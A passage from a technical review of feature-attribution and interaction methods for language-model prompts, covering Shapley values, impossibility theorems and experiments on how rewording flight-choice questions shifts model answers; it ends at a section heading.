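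Across 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with a lower IPS also tended to give the same answer across templates more often. The researchers identified four factors that reduce it:

- *Fine-tuning on instructions.* Qwen3-14B scored 1.555 before it and 1.425 after it, and almost all the other pairs changed in the same direction.
- *Size.* The Qwen2.5 models fell steadily from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion.
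- *A dense architecture.* Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, scored higher than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, for instance 1.580 against 1.483 in the Qwen3 family.
- *Worked examples in the prompt.* The first example usually brought the largest drop.

Interactions involving up to a third of the players were the most stable, and those involving more than two thirds were the least stable. All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among few words. The same patterns appeared with open-ended instructions, including paraphrased and reordered ones, in tests mostly on Llama-2 models. Matching words between paraphrases is less clear-cut, because someone has to decide that "figures" in one version corresponds to "characters" in the other.

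The evidence for these factors is uneven. Larger models were steadier, which agrees with the output-based results of Faghih and colleagues. For worked examples, the researchers used the two templates that had differed most without examples, so part of the drop could be regression to the mean. The prompts with examples also included an instruction to reply with a letter, which the five original templates lacked. The masking token, which replaced missing words, varied between models, even within the Qwen3 series, where the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions used a different one from the rest. Moving the threshold of 0.1 between 0.05 and 0.20 barely changed the model rankings, but that check can't detect an effect of the masking token.

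### Explanation or finer description?

Qin and colleagues argue that comparing a model's hidden states shows what changed between two prompts, while interactions explain why the change happened. They base this on a theorem that, for every masked version of the prompt, the interactions add up to the model's score.

The theorem is correct, but it holds for any table of numbers. With $n$ words there are $2^n$ scores and $2^n$ dividends, and either set can be computed from the other. A table filled by rolling dice would have dividends that reproduce it perfectly. If $v$ and $v'$ are the scores under the two templates, then

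$$v'(N)-v(N)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\bigl(a'(S)-a(S)\bigr),$$

so the score can't change unless at least one dividend does. Finding changed interactions behind a changed answer is therefore arithmetic, and it doesn't identify a cause.

The interactions contain more than the two answers because they also reflect the model's scores on all the masked prompts. Suppose a second template changes only one score in the "not bad" table, so that "not" by itself, a fragment nobody would send, scores +1 instead of −1. The full prompt still scores +1, but the dividend of "not" changes from −1 to +1 and the pair's dividend falls from 4 to 2. By the definitions above, the interaction of "not" reverses. Rescaling also doubles the interaction of "bad", from −0.5 to −1, although its dividend is −2 under both templates.

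With 13 players, changing the score of one single-word prompt alters 4,096 dividends, while changing only the full prompt's score alters one, the dividend of all 13 words. A large share of interactions can therefore be unstable even if the model is steady on complete questions and erratic on fragments.

The ranking by group size may have a similar cause. Small independent changes in the scores add up to much larger changes in the dividends of large groups, as in the ten-word example above. Large groups would then look least stable even if the template affected all masked prompts equally. Choosing the sparsest split into AND and OR parts may reduce this effect, but AND and OR mean the same thing for a single word, so the criterion doesn't determine how to divide that word's effect between them.

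The 50% of reversed signs is also what one would expect from unrelated numbers that are equally often positive and negative. This rate could mean that the template completely reorganizes the model's reasoning, or that most of the measured interactions are noise. IPS can't distinguish these cases, because any reversal scores 2, whether an interaction goes from 1 to −1 or from 0.11 to −0.001. Pairs of unrelated numbers with random signs and exponentially distributed sizes would have an average IPS of 1.5, and selecting groups that are salient under either template would raise this average. Without a chance level for each model, it's hard to say how much of an IPS of 1.6 reflects sensitivity.

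For now, the unstable interactions only describe the change in output in more detail. They would begin to explain it if they could be used to predict what happens with new prompts. One could use two templates to find the questions with the least stable interactions, then check whether the answers to those questions flip more often under a third template. The comparison should include a predictor that takes much less compute, the log-odds between the model's two most likely answers, because an answer flips easily when the two are almost equally likely. The template would also have to be treated as a player, because interactions between "ANSWERS::" and the question words can't be measured while the template is fixed background.

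### Pairs, larger groups and what a reader can use

Pairs seem to be enough for short film reviews, where they raised $R^2$ from 0.83 to 0.96 and larger groups added little. Larger groups helped more on HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, where $R^2$ rose from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with trios and 0.84 with groups of four. Sentiment depends largely on single words and on modifiers such as "not", while the HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from up to three sentences.

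Scoring words in pairs also suits tasks that involve matching. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Separate scores for the two mentions show that the name mattered, but only a joint score can show that the model used the match between them.

A fifty-word prompt has 1,225 pairs of words, which fit in a grid that a reader can scan for large values. Interactions among more than two words quickly become harder to read. Qin and colleagues call their interactions sparse because the top 3 to 5% nearly reproduce the model's scores, but for 13 words that is still about 500 to 800 interactions. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single credits.

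It is often better to start from a suspicion about particular words and test it in the prompt as written. For words $i$ and $j$, this takes four runs:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

Measuring the interaction between three words takes eight runs, one for each combination of words kept or replaced. The rest of the prompt stays intact in every run. The result doesn't average over prompt fragments or require a choice between interaction indices, but it still depends on the score and on what replaces the missing words.

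The interaction should be reported with the separate scores, because its sign is easy to misread. A negative interaction often means redundancy, as with two copies of the same instruction. A positive one may mean that two words support each other, or that one reverses the other, as "not" does with "bad". Their interaction is +4, and only the four separate scores (0, −1, −2 and +1) show that it comes from a reversal.

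## Whether credit predicts the effect of changing the prompt

People who see a credit next to each word of a prompt will usually conclude that the output is sensitive to words with high credit, that words with zero credit can be changed safely, and that the sign gives the direction of the effect, so removing a word with positive credit should lower the score. The word "bad" in the "not bad" example contradicts the second conclusion, but one invented example doesn't show how general the problem is.

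People do read attributions this way. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), a large positive attribution intuitively means that the feature is important for the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding entry requirements had no effect on the survival results. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP package but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

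### Three words are enough

Suppose a prompt has three interchangeable words, so that the log-odds depend only on how many of them are present. By symmetry and completeness, each word gets a third of the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. Here are three invented models:

| No words | One word | Two words | All three | Credit of each word | Change from deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
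| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | +1 | +2 |

In the top row, every word has zero credit, yet deleting any one of them lowers the score by 5. In the middle row, every word has positive credit, but deleting any one of them leaves the score unchanged, as happens when a prompt states the same fact three times. In the bottom row, deleting a word with positive credit raises the score. This could happen with three compliments if the third makes a review sound sarcastic.

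In fact, with three or more words, any list of credits is compatible with any list of leave-one-out effects. The leave-one-out effects depend only on the full prompt and the prompts that lack one word. One can hold those scores fixed and adjust the scores of the one-word prompts until the credits take any values that add up to the required total. (Two words leave less freedom, because their credits must differ by as much as their leave-one-out effects do. In "not bad", the credits are 1 and 0 and the effects are 3 and 2.)

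### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a related result for continuous inputs that covers every complete and linear attribution method, including the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

They treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near the actual input, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases. The user sees only the attribution and may also flip coins. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have the second. A user who ignores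 the attribution and rejects 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading a complete and linear attribution does better than such guessing:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, and the baseline puts some weight on the part of this interval outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models that behave in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Common neural networks meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

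The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Linearity and completeness then force that feature's credit to be the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline. The behaviour near the input leaves the baseline average open, so one can bend the function further away until the credit takes any desired value. Every credit is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2, and these functions:

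- $\max(0,\,x-1)$, which is rising at 2
- $\min(x,\,1)$, which is flat at 2
- $\min(2x,\,3-x)$, which is falling at 2

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline, $x=0$, and 1 at the input, $x=2$, so any complete method gives $x$ a credit of 1. The function $|x-1|$ equals 1 at both points, so $x$ gets no credit even though the function is increasing at the input.

The plain gradient distinguishes all of these cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to small enough changes. This guarantee is of little help with prompts, because the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another.

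### Worst cases and typical cases

Specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst model in a class, so the theorem doesn't imply that users are wrong half the time about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case. They took models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the credit at $x=1$ with the sign of the slope there. They found that the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. For example, the model $x^2-x$ is rising at 1, but the credit there is −0.75 if the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75.

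The result as stated lacks a condition on the baseline's mean. It holds if the mean is zero, but not in general. For example, if $n=2$ and the baseline is the single value 0.9, the average of $X^2$ is 0.81, which is in the permitted range, but the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. This exception shows that credit can be a good guide to local behaviour when the baseline is close to the input.

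The experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler local methods did much better: the gradient, an average of gradients at slightly altered inputs, and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input. On the image datasets, every method was close to random guessing.

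The image results are weak evidence because the features were single pixels, which rarely have much effect on a classifier. The tabular results are a fairer test. A 10% move is much smaller than the change from baseline to input, but the researchers report similar results for moves between 1% and 50% of the range. They didn't test replacing a feature with its baseline value, which is the change that credit should be best at predicting.

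### From numbers to words

Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. Prompts meet this condition because each position can hold any token in the vocabulary. But words have no natural order, so "near" has to be defined first, for example as a list of acceptable rewordings.

Under that definition, a word's credit can't determine the effect of replacing it with another word. Suppose two models both score a blank 0 and "good" 2, but one scores "decent" 2 and the other scores it −3. "Good" has a credit of 2 in both models because the calculation never runs them on "decent". Knowing the scores of all $2^n$ coalitions instead of just the $n$ credits wouldn't help either. Training often leads models to treat synonyms alike, but the paraphrase experiments of Faghih and colleagues show that this can't be relied on for a particular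 question.

The theorem doesn't apply to deleting a word if the blank that replaces it is also the baseline, because the baseline is then inside the region of interest. In a one-word prompt, the word's credit then exactly equals the effect of deleting it. In longer prompts, the two differ because of interactions between words, as in the three-word examples. Credit then also depends on the scores of prompts with most of their words missing, much as it depends on distant inputs in the theorem.

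A more recent theorem has less bearing on prompts. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees, so no single ranking can be faithful to all of them. Someone studying one fixed language model doesn't need a ranking that holds for other models.

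### Products, contrasts and actions

Kumar and colleagues argue that the additivity axiom makes Shapley values informative only about additive models. They consider a model that multiplies its inputs, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If any input is missing, the expected product is zero, so only the full set of inputs has any value and all the inputs get equal credit. If the two inputs are 100 and 0.01, their product is 1 and each gets a credit of 1/2. Yet adding 1 to the first input raises the product by 0.01, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 100.

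To show what additivity contributes, Kumar and colleagues construct a rule that drops it and keeps the other axioms. The rule gives no credit to features that never matter and divides the total equally among the rest. In a linear model, a feature with a huge effect would get the same credit as one with a tiny effect, which nobody would accept as an explanation. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about a model that multiplies its features.

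Splitting a product equally is a reasonable way to divide credit, as the comparison with integrated gradients showed. It misleads only when used to measure how much a small change matters. With words, the equal split also doesn't show whether the model accepts many synonyms for one word and none for another.

On contrast, Kumar and colleagues argue that when the baseline is an average over many inputs, there may be no input that produces the average output. Merrick and Taly's advice to choose a meaningful reference largely answers this. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over every possible contrast gives people the explanation they want. They borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If a beetle has both mutations,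 and a coalition is worth 1 when it is enough for long wings and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value of the temperature is 2/3 and that of each mutation is 1/6. This division is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the 1/6 that the beetle would still have long wings without one of the mutations.

The argument about action is the most direct test of the sign. Let a person's score be

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2,$$

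where $x$ has a standard normal distribution across the population. The average score is 0. Someone with $x=1$ scores 2, so the only input gets a credit of +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would be even better, but 2 is the maximum, and raising $x$ to 2 would halve the score. Choosing a desirable reference doesn't solve the problem when there are several inputs, because the credit still averages the effect of that one change with many others.

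### Logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva judge Shapley values by a standard taken from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

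*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) illustrates this with a function that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees it. That makes $x_3$ irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8 because the calculation also covers cases in which $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0. This zero is less damaging than it looks, because flipping $x_1$ alone doesn't change the output when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal.

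A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. As a four-feature example, suppose a moderation prompt reports the results of three checks and contains the rule "Flag the message if exactly one check fails". All three checks passed, so the model doesn't flag the message, and deleting the rule would change nothing. If the calculation fills in missing features at random, with each check equally likely to pass or fail and the rule equally likely to be there or not, each check gets −0.12 and the rule gets +0.17. The rule gets the most credit because it makes a flag more likely when some of the results are unknown.

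The proofs give little indication of how common this is. For four features, they establish that at least 249 of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions give an irrelevant feature some credit, and Huang and Marques-Silva describe such bounds as loose. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they later measured how often an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in two published decision trees. This happened for 19.7% of the inputs to the first tree, which makes a medical diagnosis, and 16.8% of the inputs to the second, which judges ripeness. In five other small classifiers, the share was between 11.5% and 33.3%. The figures for the trees cover every possible combination of values, including any that would never occur in practice, but they show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions.

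### Is relevance the right standard?

One objection Huang and Marques-Silva discuss is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them refutes neither. They reply that if a credit is zero for a crucial feature and large for one that plays no part, they can't see what it could mean without misleading people. They also quote earlier claims that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets no credit, and consider these disproved. But the moderation rule changes the value of some coalitions, so giving it credit doesn't violate the null-player axiom. The quoted claims are false only if "influence" means influence on this particular prediction, which is how most readers would understand it.

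Another objection is that the results depend on averaging over random inputs, and that a fixed baseline might avoid them. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that baselines caused even more mismatches in their first experiments. The phrase "not bad" also shows that a fixed baseline doesn't always prevent a mismatch. If absent words are replaced with blanks, both words are needed for a positive reading, so both are relevant, but "bad" gets zero credit.

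Relevance also has problems as a standard for prompts. If any text may replace the other words, the replacement could be an instruction to ignore everything else and answer differently. Hardly any set of words short of the whole prompt would then guarantee the answer, so nearly every word would count as relevant. The definition is useful only if the analyst limits the replacements, for instance to blanks. It also ignores changes in probability that leave the answer the same, so a word that raises the probability of "Yes" from 55% to 90% may count as irrelevant.

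### Changing the value function

The same research group now puts the blame on the value function rather than on Shapley's formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two inputs and these outputs:

| | Second input is 1 | Second input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First input is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First input is 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

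The actual value of both inputs is 1. Changing the first input alone raises the output to 1.5, but its credit is 0. Changing the second alone has no effect, yet it gets a credit of 0.25. The first input's credit is 0 because it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when it is added first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when it is added second, so its contributions cancel. The researchers constructed similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

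Their solution gives a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, then applies the usual Shapley formula. In this example, the first input gets all the credit. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) considers several alternatives, including the average rate at which the prediction stays the same. With that option, the credits don't depend on how the classes are numbered, but they can still be misleading in the original way. With the sufficiency function, a feature gets zero credit if and only if it is irrelevant. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient coalition insufficient, so contributions are never negative and can't cancel each other out.

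This corrects the meaning of a zero credit, but the credits no longer have a sign, so they don't show which way a word pushes the answer. They also don't predict the effect of deleting a word. If "terrible" and "awful" are each enough for a negative reading, each gets a credit of 1/2, although deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged.

For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency on a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's five highest-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a dataset about irises. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong given the higher figures. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better. Sampling could also cause trouble with long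 prompts, because a set of words counts as sufficient if no sampled text containing them gives a different answer. A set therefore passes whenever the sample has no other text with those words in place.

### Division and prediction

The best defence of attribution is that it is meant to divide the difference between two outputs among the words of a prompt, according to stated rules, and not to predict the effects of edits. Similarly, three partners can each receive a third of a firm's profit without this implying that the profit would fall by a third if one of them left. On this view, the critics are wrong to fault attribution for failing to predict the effects of edits, because it can divide the difference correctly without predicting them.

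This defence deals with several of the criticisms. The equal split of a product is sensible if every factor is necessary. The credit of +2 at the maximum of $f$ is right because only one input can receive it. Even the credit for the unused moderation rule is a correct average over the coalitions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is then a warning about how people use attributions, not evidence of an error in the calculation.

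But this defence doesn't make a zero any clearer, since large effects that cancel can still produce a share of zero. The choice of baseline also remains open to criticism, since dividing up a difference is only worthwhile if someone cares about that difference.

The more serious difficulty is that partners divide profits in order to be paid, whereas people ask for attributions in order to fix a prompt, find a bias or check that a model uses the right evidence. All of these tasks involve expectations about what the model would do with a different input. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can help guide such investigations, but doubt that they directly answer any specific question in them. The defence shows that attributions are correct by their own standard, but not that this standard suits the people who use them.

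*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) presents a position between the two sides. The researchers accept that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. They don't propose abandoning attributions, but they want whoever provides an explanation to add a card stating which conclusions the explanation supports. For SHAP, the card would show how stable the credits are and whether interactions are weak enough to connect the credits to the prediction. The researchers designed these cards for tables of data about people, but a report on a prompt could include similar information.

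If the score is a sum of separate effects, one for each word, a word's credit equals its leave-one-out effect and so predicts what deleting it will do. Under the weaker condition that a word's marginal contributions never change sign, a credit of zero means that the word has no effect in any coalition, and a positive credit means that deleting the word can't raise the score. The size of the effect remains uncertain, because the leave-one-out effect can be up to $n$ times the credit, where $n$ is the number of words. In a fifty-word prompt, deleting a word with a credit of 0.02 could still lower the score by 1.

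An analyst would have to run many coalitions to confirm either condition, whereas measuring all the leave-one-out effects takes only $n+1$ runs. Neither condition helps predict the effect of a rewording.

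## Dividing the effect of rewording among edits and words

An analyst can divide the effect of a rewording by treating the individual edits as the players. Mohammadi does this in the 2026 version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* and presents the results alongside an ordinary attribution to the words of the same prompts.

The first version, *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* (2024), included only the attribution to words. Three Llama-2 models chose between two flights, and words such as "flights" and "Flight" got more credit than the prices did, an effect Mohammadi called token noise. Replacing "Flight" with "Option" and "Costs" with "Priced at" changed the largest model's choice considerably. Mohammadi warned that the credits don't predict the effect of replacing a word, although here they seemed to show which words to replace. The later version has the data to check whether they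 predict that effect.

### The flight question

In the main example, Mohammadi asks a model which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta it prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours, and the prompt ends with a request for a single letter. Market researchers use questions like this to simulate customers, so they need to know whether an answer reflects the flights or the phrasing.

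Each price can be $200 or $350 and each travel time 2 or 5 hours, which gives sixteen versions of the question. In ten, one flight is clearly better, in four the flights are identical, and in two, including the one above, the customer has to choose between saving money and saving time. There are similar sets of questions about hotels and smartphones. The models, all open, are Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. The score is the log-odds of "A" against "B", which Mohammadi reads directly from the model.

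The simplest test changes one detail and runs the model again. Adding four invisible zero-width spaces raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, making A the more likely answer. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593, but "A" remained the more likely answer.

The invisible characters reversed the answer but had the smaller effect, moving the log-odds by about 0.4, compared with 2.0 for the blank lines. A shift of 0.4 reverses an answer that starts at a probability of 44%, but only raises a probability of 90% to 93%. How often harmless changes reverse an answer therefore depends a lot on how many questions are close calls.

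Gemma 4 31B shows the opposite pattern. With up to 200 line breaks, its probability of choosing flight A never rose above one in a thousand, yet its log-odds ranged over 5.19. Mohammadi warns that this model would look stable in a study that measured only probabilities. For someone simulating customers it is stable, since it would pick flight B practically every time. The variation in log-odds matters only if some other change brings the model closer to even odds.

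### Edits as players

In the edit game, the players are ten changes to the prompt. Four change words:

- "the following" becomes "these"
- "costs" becomes "is priced at"
- "Flight" becomes "Option" in the two option lines
- "Answer with a single" becomes "Reply with one"

The other six change only layout or punctuation, for example by adding a blank line, joining the two option lines or putting "A or B" in parentheses. An eleventh player is a real change in flight A's price, from $200 to $350 or the reverse.

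The baseline is the original prompt, and each coalition is a set of edits made to it. The edits affect separate places in the text, so their order doesn't change the resulting prompt. Eleven edits form 2,048 coalitions, and Mohammadi scored them all. Every prompt scored is a complete question that somebody could have typed. By completeness, the credits sum to the score of the fully edited prompt minus the score of the original, which is the total effect of the rewording.

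Here are some results for Muse Glimmer on the main flight question, in log-odds towards "A". The Shapley values come from the game with the ten edits at the original price.

| Edit | Shapley value | Alone | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flight" to "Option" | +0.34 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| "A or B" in parentheses | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| "costs" to "is priced at" | +0.09 | +0.38 | −0.12 |
| Joining the option lines | −0.08 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
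| Raising A's price to $350 | – | −3.25 | −2.50 |

The "alone" column gives the effect of making only that change to the original prompt. The "left out" column gives the leave-one-out effect, which is what the change adds when the other nine edits have already been made. Joining the option lines raises the score by 0.38 as the only edit and lowers it by 0.38 as the last one, so its Shapley value is close to zero, like that of "bad" in "not bad". This is why Mohammadi reports both effects beside the Shapley value.

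The three numbers also have different uses. A researcher about to make one edit needs the "alone" effect, and one who has already made all ten and may undo one needs the "left out" effect. The Shapley value is for dividing the total. The "alone" and "left out" effects need no further runs, since the game already includes those prompts. They don't cover cases where only some of the other edits have been made, but with every combination scored, an analyst can look up any of those cases.

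Rewording can change the effect an experiment is meant to measure. Raising A's price lowered the log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording but by 2.50 after the ten edits, about a quarter less.

### Ten edits against $150

For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of those questions. Results were similar for the hotel and smartphone questions.

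This comparison adds up the sizes of the ten credits and ignores their signs. For Muse Glimmer on the main question, the sizes sum to 1.16, but the credits sum to only about +0.50. Making all ten edits raises the probability of "A" from 44% to 56%, while raising the price lowers it to 3%. A longer list of edits would also tend to increase the total. Mohammadi makes a similar point with an invented case in which a price change has a credit of 10 and ten edits have 2 each. Together the edits then have twice as much credit as the price change, although each edit has a fifth as much.

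A single edit usually had far less effect than the price change. For Muse Glimmer, the price change had a median credit of 1.51, and no edit had a median above 0.33. For Gemma 4 12B, the price change had a median of 9.74, and no edit had a median above 0.32. The results support the claim that several harmless edits can together have an effect comparable to a price change, but not that a typical rewording matters as much as a $150 change in price.

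A better measure of the practical damage is how much rewording changes an estimate that a market researcher would use, such as the model's willingness to pay for a shorter flight. Mohammadi calculated this by fitting a regression to the sixteen scores and dividing the effect of an hour of travel by the effect of a dollar. For Muse Glimmer, the estimate was $61 an hour at the original wording, but it ranged from $47 to $86 over the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. For Gemma 4 31B, it ranged from $44 to $57. These are the extremes of a large set, but a researcher who tried only one wording would not know where in the range their estimate fell.

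### Words as players

The word game is the usual kind of attribution. Its 49 players are the words, the line breaks and some of the punctuation in the flight question. Each price or travel time forms one player with its unit. An underscore replaces a missing word, while missing line breaks and separate punctuation marks are deleted. Mohammadi sampled 1,000 orders in which the players join, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question.

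None of those prompts contains the word "Option", so the word game can't measure the effect of using it. Mohammadi illustrates the gap with two invented models:

- One scores 1 when the prompt states the price and 0 when it doesn't, whether the other words are masked or in their original form. A rewording adds 5. The word game gives the price all the credit and the other words none, although rewording them has a much larger effect.
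- Another scores −9 whenever the other words are masked. Otherwise it scores 1 with the price and 0 without it, in either wording. The price gets a credit of 0.5 and the other words get 9.5. The price has only 5% of the credit, yet rewording has no effect at all.

To see whether the two games agree in practice, Mohammadi compared each edit's credit with the total credit of the words it touched, ignoring signs. Across the sixteen flight questions, the median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model, and only 10 to 12 of the questions had a positive correlation. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten edits, but the medians should have been much higher if word credits were a good guide to the effects of rewording.

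In Muse Glimmer's word game for the main flight question, for example, the two occurrences of "Flight" got credits of 0.03 and 0.01, among the smallest of the 49. But replacing them with "Option" got the largest credit of the ten edits. The 2024 method, which uses words' credits to choose which ones to replace, would not have chosen "Flight".

### A page of underscores

These are the word game's results for the four prices and travel times and the three most influential other words in the same prompt:

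| Word | Shapley value | Alone | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | +0.19 | +0.25 | +1.88 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | +0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | +1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | +0.06 | −2.31 |
| "or" | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "B:" (option label) | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "B." (instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

To summarize such a profile, Mohammadi computes the attribute share. If $A$ is the set of prices and travel times and $N$ the set of all players, it is

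$$q=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in N}|\phi_i|}.$$

Here it is 11.2%. The instruction in the last line received more credit than any other part of the prompt, and Mohammadi concludes that Muse Glimmer's answer depends more on that instruction than on the flights.

The baseline suggests a less worrying explanation. The 49 credits sum to about −3.4, and the full prompt scores −0.25, so the prompt made of underscores must score about +3.1, or a 96% probability of "A". The credits therefore account for the drop from 96% on the underscores to 44% on the real question. "B.", "B:" and "or" contribute about −3.0 of the −3.4, and restoring "B." alone lowers the probability of "A" from 96% to about 14%. Much of the credit thus reflects the presence of B as an option, which any sensible respondent would have to notice. To learn how the model weighed the two flights, an analyst should keep the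 labels and the instruction in every coalition.

The prices and travel times also have a larger effect in the complete prompt than their Shapley values indicate. Removing any one of them changed the score by 1.50 to 2.31, while their Shapley values were between 0.03 and 0.37 in size. The Shapley values are smaller because they average in many prompts where an item such as "$350" stands alone among underscores and gives the model little information. Computing the attribute share from the "left out" column for all 49 players instead raises it from 11% to about 25%.

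The sign of a word's credit predicted the effect of removing that word only moderately well. On the flight questions, the credit and the effect had the same sign for a median of 66 to 75% of the words with measurable effects, depending on the model, compared with around 50% expected by chance.

### How small is the share?

The attribute share was a minority in every model's median, but with so many other players, that is hard to avoid. If all 49 players had equal credit, the four prices and travel times would hold 4/49, or 8.2%. To reach a majority, each would need more than eleven times the credit of an average other player. The medians for the flight questions are easier to judge on that basis:

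| Model | Median attribute share | Average price or time compared with average other player |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 1.1 times |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 2.7 times |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 4.0 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 6.8 times |

So the prices and times stand out strongly in Gemma 4 31B and hardly at all in Muse Glimmer. But a low share doesn't mean that a model ignores the prices or chooses badly. On all ten questions where one flight was clearly better, every model, including Muse Glimmer, gave that flight a probability above 90%.

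Mohammadi also checked how the share depends on the set-up, using Qwen. Merging words into larger players had the greatest effect:

| Players | Median attribute share | Share if all players had equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| 49 words and marks | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| 10 phrases, such as "costs $200" | 40.8% | 40% |
| The 4 values and everything else as one player | 64.7% | 80% |

The share more than triples from top to bottom, but it starts well above what equal credit would give and ends below it. The model is the same throughout, so neither trend shows a change in it. Merging players also changes how joint effects are split, which can lower the share. In an invented game from Mohammadi, merging two players lowers their share from 40% to 37.5%. The share also depends on which words count as attributes. When words such as "flights", "costs" and the option labels were also included, the share in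 the 49-player game rose to 75.7%.

The placeholder and the scale had less effect. Mohammadi replaced the underscore placeholder with an empty string or random tokens, and the log-odds scale with the probability or its logarithm. The median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. The credits of single words were less stable. Changing the placeholder reversed the sign of 25 to 29% of them, and changing the scale reversed the sign of 11 to 13%.

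Many of those words probably had credits close to zero. Qwen was also the least precise of the four models, because its log-odds for the same prompt could differ by up to 0.31 between technically equivalent ways of computing them. The check supports the overall share for this model and this way of dividing the prompt, but not the exact credit of any particular word.

### A framing cue that depends on the wording

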